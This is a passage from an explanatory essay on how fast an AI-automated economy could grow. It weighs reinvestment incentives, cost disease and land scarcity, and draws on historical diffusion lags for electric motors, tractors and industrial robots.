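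Davidson and Hadshar are more hopeful and expect existing capital to speed up early robot production. Both views can be right. Tesla converted part of a car plant into a robot line within months, but robots are only a small part of a self-copying economy, and there is no similar stock of idle buildings that could be turned into power stations.

### AI directing human workers

Households might gain sooner if AI could raise output before there were many robots. Davidson and Hadshar propose that an industrial explosion would begin with such a stage. Manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would watch and advise each person as they worked. The systems would also redesign whole production processes and coordinate large projects. This needs no advance in robotics, so it could start as soon as AI was good enough at planning and instruction.

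Robot production could also start in many countries at once. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build robots with the machines their factories already have.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output could rise about tenfold, and the forum version of their note says this could happen "within a few years". They multiply three gains:

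| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Each worker performs more like the best workers | about 2 times |
| Each firm is run more like the best firms | about 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual jobs | about 2 times |

The product is 12, rounded to about 10. The doubling per worker comes from studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. The threefold gain comes from comparing top firms with average ones.

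These gains overlap. The best firms do well partly because they hire the best workers and own better equipment, so multiplying the two figures counts some of the same advantage twice. Threefold also looks high for factories. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top produces about twice as much as one near the bottom from the same labour, equipment and materials. Bringing an average plant up to the top level would therefore raise its output by perhaps 40%.

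Equipment sets a tighter limit. Doubling the number of workers can't double the output of a smelter already running at capacity. Binder's growth rates for different levels of equipment use imply that American industry could get about a third more from its present machines by running them day and night, and roughly twice as much if they never stopped. Better management could also raise output per machine-hour, but a tenfold rise in output would take ten times as much ore and far more electricity, which existing mines and power stations couldn't supply.

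A one-off gain of between a third and a doubling is more plausible for physical goods. That would still be a large benefit, and it would come early because it needs few new factories. Binder's fastest results already assume that plants run around the clock, so this gain can't simply be added to them. Work that depends little on machinery, such as repairs and home building, could improve by more.

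Davidson and Hadshar say that the tenfold figure is uncertain and that the speed of this stage would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. Many workers would object to having their every movement filmed and assessed.

### Would owners really reinvest most of the output?

Today's low rate of investment is a poor guide to how much an automated economy would invest. Binder points out that a firm gains little from building a factory it can't staff, so most investment now only replaces what has worn out. If machines could staff the factory, the return on building it would be far higher.

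Economists have a standard formula for how much people would then save. If an economy could grow at a rate g by reinvesting everything, people who balance present against future consumption choose growth of

(g − ρ) / θ.

Here ρ measures how much households prefer consumption now to consumption later, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. When ρ is small, the share they reinvest is about 1/θ. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives estimates of θ from about 1 to 2, which imply that households would reinvest between half of output and nearly all of it. With θ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1, a possible growth rate of 0.59 a year falls to 0.33. People who feared a catastrophe would have a higher ρ and save less. Binder himself doubts that the formula describes how anyone would behave in an economy changing so fast.

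A commenter on his calculation raises the more basic objection that factories produce things because somebody eventually wants them, so growth should be limited by how fast people's wants grow, and nobody needs a new car every other day. Another commenter replies that the owners of automated factories could keep expanding them whatever the public wanted, as settlers might on an alien planet. The owners might do so because they are in an arms race or want to remake the world to suit an ideology. The first commenter answers that these are special scenarios, not a normal extension of today's economy.

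The possibility that people will have all the goods they want is a good reason to doubt that output would keep doubling for decades, but it matters little for the first tenfold rise. Most people live far below the standard of a wealthy American, so they would want the goods. But they might not be able to pay for them if they had lost their wages and owned none of the machines.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) show that early automation may depend partly on workers' savings, which then shrink as automation replaces their jobs and they lose wages. They define breakaway as the point at which income from machines and AI generates enough saving to pay for further automation. Their model is theoretical and gives no date for breakaway.

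This problem may be small in practice, because poorer workers save very little. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity reports the economist Atif Mian's finding that the bottom half of Americans save effectively nothing. Total saving would probably rise if income moved from them to the owners of machines, but it may rise late. *When Does Domestic Saving Matter for Economic Growth?* cites a wide body of evidence that countries start to grow faster before they start to save more.

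Competition is the strongest reason to expect high reinvestment. Binder compares two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first is more than twice as large after two years:

e^(0.8 × 2) / e^(0.4 × 2) = e^0.8 ≈ 2.2.

Firms would face the same pressure, because a firm that paid out its profits would soon be much smaller than a rival that reinvested them. In a later interview, Binder argues that any agreement to grow slowly would therefore be unstable.

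Forethought speculates that cutting off trade might temporarily reduce a leading country's output to a third of its previous level. The country might still accept this loss if its economy was doubling every year or faster, because it would soon recover and then dominate its rivals. Voters might refuse such a sacrifice, and a government that doesn't have to win elections could hold consumption down for longer.

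Even when rivalry between states speeds up growth, it can also hurt households. Making tanks and missiles uses steel and factory time but adds no capacity to make other goods, so an arms race could delay new factories and homes. Competition between firms helps consumers more, because at least some firms have to win customers by selling cheaper goods.

### What more factories do not supply

Some things would stay scarce after a tenfold rise in output, and well-located land is the most important of these for ordinary households. Suppose a house near a city centre costs $500,000, half for the building and half for the plot. If robots cut building costs by 90% and the land price stayed the same, the house would cost $275,000. But buyers who can afford $500,000 may bid up the price of the plot to $475,000, leaving the house no cheaper. Robots could relieve the shortage by building taller blocks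 and faster railways if local rules allowed it, though there would still not be room for everyone on the same seafront.

Human services would also become expensive compared with goods. Economists call this cost disease, an idea from work by William Baumol and William Bowen in the 1960s. Their best-known example is a string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as when it was written.

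Suppose a factory worker makes ten shirts an hour, a hairdresser gives two haircuts an hour, and both earn the same wage. A haircut then costs as much as five shirts. If better machines let the factory worker make 100 shirts an hour, wages in the factory rise, and the salon has to match them or lose its staff. A haircut now costs as much as 50 shirts, though the hairdresser works no faster. People can afford as many haircuts as before, because an hour of factory work still buys two.

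Under full automation, factories would no longer compete with salons for workers, so rising factory productivity would no longer push up hairdressers' wages. The price of a haircut would depend on how many people offered haircuts and how much the owners of machines would pay for them. That price could fall in dollars and still rise relative to the price of shirts, if shirts got cheaper faster. A hairdresser who kept the same hourly pay while goods became 90% cheaper could buy ten times as many goods.

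Binder accepts that cost disease is real but says it would not stop factories from expanding. He expects robots to cook, clean and drive, but says people may want humans to keep jobs such as babysitting and singing. A machine that did these jobs equally well might still be a poor substitute, because customers partly want another person's attention.

Status goods are scarce by definition. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in the 1970s, because their value depends on other people not having them. A factory can make a perfect copy of a famous painting for every home, but only one person can own the original. Front-row seats and places at the most exclusive school are also limited. As ordinary goods got cheaper, people would have more money left to compete for these, and their prices would rise without any increase in supply.

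## How long past technologies took to spread

The estimate that output would rise tenfold about nine years after full automation assumes that investors start building automated factories as soon as machines can do the work. Past technologies rarely caught on that promptly. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983), American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but sixteen years later motors still supplied less than 5% of their driving power.

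The diffusion lag is the delay between a technology's first working use and its widespread use. It combines several delays, which can overlap:

- Arrival is the time from invention to first use in a particular country.
- Spread is the time from first use there until most potential users have the technology.
- Payoff is the time until the technology raises productivity, which can come well after most users have it.

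Spread often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. The usual formula is

share of users = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))),

where half of all users have the technology at time t₀ and b sets the speed. The share rises from 10% to 90% in 4.39 / b years. Early on, the number of users doubles every 0.69 / b years, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 6.3 of these early doubling times. A technology whose users doubled every year at first would take just over six years.

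Most technologies have taken much longer to spread. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, by Manuelli and Seshadri, cites a study of 265 innovations in which adoption typically took 15 to 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%. That implies adoption doubled every 2.4 to 4.7 years early on. Hybrid corn took only 4 to 12 years, depending on the place, and steam locomotives took 54.

### Electric motors in factories

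A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned long shafts under the ceiling. Belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Most of the first factories to adopt electricity replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, lift materials with overhead cranes and add new rooms without installing more drive shafts. In 1901, an engineering professor who had collected manufacturers' reports said that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. Fuel savings mattered much less because fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs.

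Devine's figures show how long the payoff took. The productivity columns set 1879 at 100.

| Year | Electric share of driving power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% in the decade to 1919 and by 72% in the next decade. David and Wright attribute the acceleration to factories organised around electric power (*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, 1999). Assembly lines and other changes of the 1920s also contributed.

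Long-lived equipment caused part of the delay. Few owners would scrap a working steam engine and its shafts, so individual motors spread mainly through new plants. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with an electric motor in 1962. Redesign also took time. Toolmakers had to rebuild their machines around motors, and engineers were still debating in 1926 whether every machine needed its own. Factories also had to wait for power companies to grow. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity.

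Homes were no quicker to adopt electricity. Only 3% had electric light by 1900, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. It describes a 1990 article in which the economist Paul David used electrification to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

### Tractors on farms

In the American Midwest, 7% of farms had a tractor in 1920, 26% in 1930, 42% in 1940 and 71% in 1950, according to *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017). In the South, only 8% of farms had one in 1940.

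Manuelli and Seshadri argue that farmers were right to wait before buying tractors. Horses needed more labour than tractors, but labour was cheap. Real farm wages hardly changed from 1910 to 1930, halved by 1934, then doubled in the 1940s. An index of tractor quality also more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. A model in which farmers choose the cheapest mix of horses, tractors and labour each year closely matches the spread of tractors. The model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed at their 1910 level.

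Gross thinks this explanation misses how much a tractor's usefulness depended on the crop. Early models sat low and had fixed wheels, so they crushed growing corn. A 1922 study found that they could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% for crops grown in rows. A corn farmer who bought a tractor still needed horses for the rest, and those horses could also do the tractor's work.

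The manufacturer International Harvester began selling a tractor suited to both wheat and corn in 1925, after nearly cancelling the project four years earlier. Gross finds that tractors spread fastest in wheat-growing counties from 1925 to 1930 and in corn-growing counties over the next decade. The pattern remains when he accounts for farm size, debt, labour costs and other differences. He estimates that if early tractors had suited corn as well as wheat, about a quarter more Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930.

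Wages help explain why tractor adoption sped up across the country in the 1940s, and the design of early tractors explains why corn farmers started late. A shortage of credit is a less convincing general cause, since about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car by 1930 but only a quarter had a tractor.

### Industrial robots

General Motors installed the first industrial robot in 1961, at a plant in New Jersey, to unload hot metal castings. The International Federation of Robotics puts the number of robots at work at about 3,000 in 1973, 66,000 in 1983, 800,000 in 2003 and 5 million in 2025. The doubling time lengthened from 2.2 years between 1973 and 1983 to 5.6 years between 1983 and 2003 and 8.3 years between 2003 and 2025. Factories were still far from full adoption in 2023, with one robot for about every 62 workers worldwide, compared with one for every ten in South Korea.

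Robots spread slowly mainly because they were not good enough. A robot that can't see or adapt needs parts in exactly the right place. Car makers could spread the high cost of setting one up over hundreds of thousands of identical welds, but a workshop making small batches could not.

Cheap labour also slowed the spread of robots, because manufacturers could move production to low-wage countries instead of automating it. China, now the largest buyer of robots, had few until its wages rose. Redesigning factories was also difficult. In the 1980s, General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and automation, with disappointing results. Its joint venture with Toyota in California achieved higher productivity with much less automation by reorganising the work.

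### Crossing borders

A worldwide rise in living standards depends on technology spreading between countries, but most studies of spread cover only one country. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and the lag was shorter for newer technologies. In the paper's 2008 version, they reported an average of 47 years and said that adoption began speeding up long before computers. Because records rarely show when a country first used a technology, Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the technology's growth curve there.

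*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of its estimates.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 117 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 |
| Solar panels | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
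| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Across all 31 technologies, the lag is about 1.1% shorter for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves every 62 years. Extending that trend to a technology invented in 2030 gives a lag of seven or eight years. Physical machines may take longer than the trend implies, since solar panels and electric cars have much longer lags than digital technologies of similar age.

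After a technology arrives in a country, its use still has to spread. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Comin and another economist, Martí Mestieri, separates the date of arrival from the intensity of use for 25 technologies. Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but falling behind in how much they use them, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018). Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries' intensity of use averages 53% of the rich-country level, or 44% in another calculation.

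Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology narrows by about 4% a year, which halves it in 17 years. The gap has closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Fink and colleagues even find that developing countries use 4G more intensively than rich ones, but their data count people within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

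### Biases in the historical record

Studies of diffusion mostly cover technologies that succeeded, which makes widespread adoption look more certain than it is. Fink and colleagues, for example, limit their sample to major technologies that both rich and poor countries have widely adopted. Supersonic passenger jets, which airlines flew for 27 years and then abandoned, would not qualify.

Famous examples can also make adoption look slower than it is. Economists often study factory motors and tractors because their slow spread needs explaining, and give less attention to technologies that spread quickly, such as cash machines in India, which Manuelli and Seshadri mention.

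For recent technologies, by contrast, the average lag is biased downward. Data ending in 2023 can't contain a lag of more than 14 years for a network launched in 2009, and countries still without such a network are missing from the average. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from counting only the early adopters. The measured lag also depends on the invention date chosen. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the roads in the 1890s.

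### The fastest industrialisations

Economies have grown quickly by adopting technology that already existed. South Korea's output grew by roughly 9% a year from the early 1960s to the early 1990s, doubling about every eight years. China's grew by nearly 10% a year for over three decades after 1978, doubling every seven years or a little more. Comin and Hobijn find that the booms in Japan and later in East Asia coincided with large cuts in the time these countries took to adopt new technologies.

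Heavy industry grew faster than the economy as a whole. China's steel output rose from about 130 million tonnes in 2000 to 640 million in 2010, doubling every 4.3 years. South Korea's rose from about half a million tonnes in 1970 to 8.6 million in 1980, doubling every 2.4 years from a very small base.

These countries had to train workers and move them from farms to factories, steps that robots would make unnecessary. They also ran into diminishing returns, because fewer spare workers were left to run each new machine. Their growth rates therefore don't set an upper limit on how fast an automated economy could grow.

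Past growth rates are still a reason for caution. China invested over 40% of its output in the 2000s and took about seven years to double that output. Binder's automated economy invests half its output and eventually doubles every 20 months. Some of the difference comes from the shortage of labour, and some from China's heavy spending on housing and roads. But no country has planned, approved and built new industry across a whole economy at close to the pace Binder calculates.

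### The argument that AI will spread slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish three steps: improving AI methods, developing useful products, and changing how people and organisations work so that they can use those products. Better models speed up the first step, but the later steps depend on how fast firms reorganise work, employees learn and regulators accept the risks. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill, as in medicine. Electrification is one of their main examples.

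Jones points out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and stresses that a change can still be very large if it takes 30 years instead of five.

Binder replies that diffusion would only delay an industrial explosion, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is true of the calendar date of abundance, but less true of the time between full automation and abundance, because even a five-year delay would lengthen the nine-year estimate by more than half.

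His other reply is that AI able to do a whole job would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. An employer who hires an accountant doesn't have to rebuild the office. This argument is strong for remote work, where an AI system can use the same software and messages as a person. It is weaker for AI that does only part of a job, because someone then has to reorganise the rest of the job around it.

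### Use of AI and measured output

Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of American adults under 65 used it in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT launched. Three years after their mass-market launches, the personal computer had reached about 20% and the internet about 30%.

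Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing how fast generative AI and computers spread, because a computer cost thousands of dollars, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. Many people also use chatbots only occasionally. Bick and his colleagues estimate that people used generative AI in about 6% of working hours in August 2025.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that about 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Their answers mostly describe chatbots and other assistants rather than AI agents that can complete long tasks alone, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a full substitute for a worker would raise output.

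Physical work is further behind, because makers still have few useful humanoid robots to sell.

### Which delays capable AI would remove

Full automation by definition ends the delay caused by machines not being good enough. Much of the tractor's slow spread, and most of the industrial robot's, happened before the machine could do the whole job. Adding 30 years of historical lag to the date of full automation would therefore count that delay twice. But machines will probably be able to do some tasks years before others, and many firms may wait, as the corn farmers did, for a machine that can do everything they need.

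Cheap labour would slow the adoption of robots much less in rich countries than in poor ones. A $100,000 robot that works continuously for three years costs about $3.80 an hour, or $7.60 with maintenance. That is far below an American factory wage but above what many workers in Asia and Africa earn, so poorer countries might adopt robots only after prices fell. Displaced workers might also accept lower pay, which would weaken the case for replacing the workers who remained. Falling wages weakened the case for tractors in the same way in the early 1930s.

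Buyers may also wait because they expect a better or cheaper model. Suppose a $30,000 robot will cost half as much next year. Buying now means losing $15,000 in value. That loss hardly matters if the robot works around the clock and its work is worth $30 an hour, or $262,800 over the year. At $2 an hour, the work would be worth only $17,520, and waiting would start to make sense.

AI could considerably shorten the time it takes to redesign workplaces. Factory owners took decades to learn how to use electric motors, partly because each firm had to rely on its own trials and on engineers' meetings. AI systems could copy a successful layout to every similar plant at once. Someone would still have to test the first version in a real factory, and some failures appear only after months of production.

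Robots could also bring a large gain before factories are redesigned around them. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little because power was a small part of a factory's costs. Wages are a much larger part of the economy's costs, so a robot that took over a worker's place on an existing line could save a lot.

Laws, liability and public trust would slow adoption even if the machines worked perfectly. A regulator might want a year of accident data before allowing robots to work near people, even if an AI system could write the safety case in minutes. Workers and voters could also resist. Historians partly attribute the slow spread of tractors in the American South to sharecropping, a system in which landowners relied on tenants' labour and which better engineering alone would not have changed.

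Old equipment would be the smallest obstacle, because an industrial explosion could happen without most existing firms converting. New plants could adopt the technology first, as they did with electric motors. If new factories doubled total capacity three times, old factories that never converted would make up at most an eighth of it.

A few willing investors could therefore start the process while most firms held back. Binder's formula for a self-expanding automated sector implies that even a fall in outside investment to a thousandth of GDP a year would delay the process by about eight years rather than several decades, provided that at least one country with enough energy and materials let the factories keep growing.
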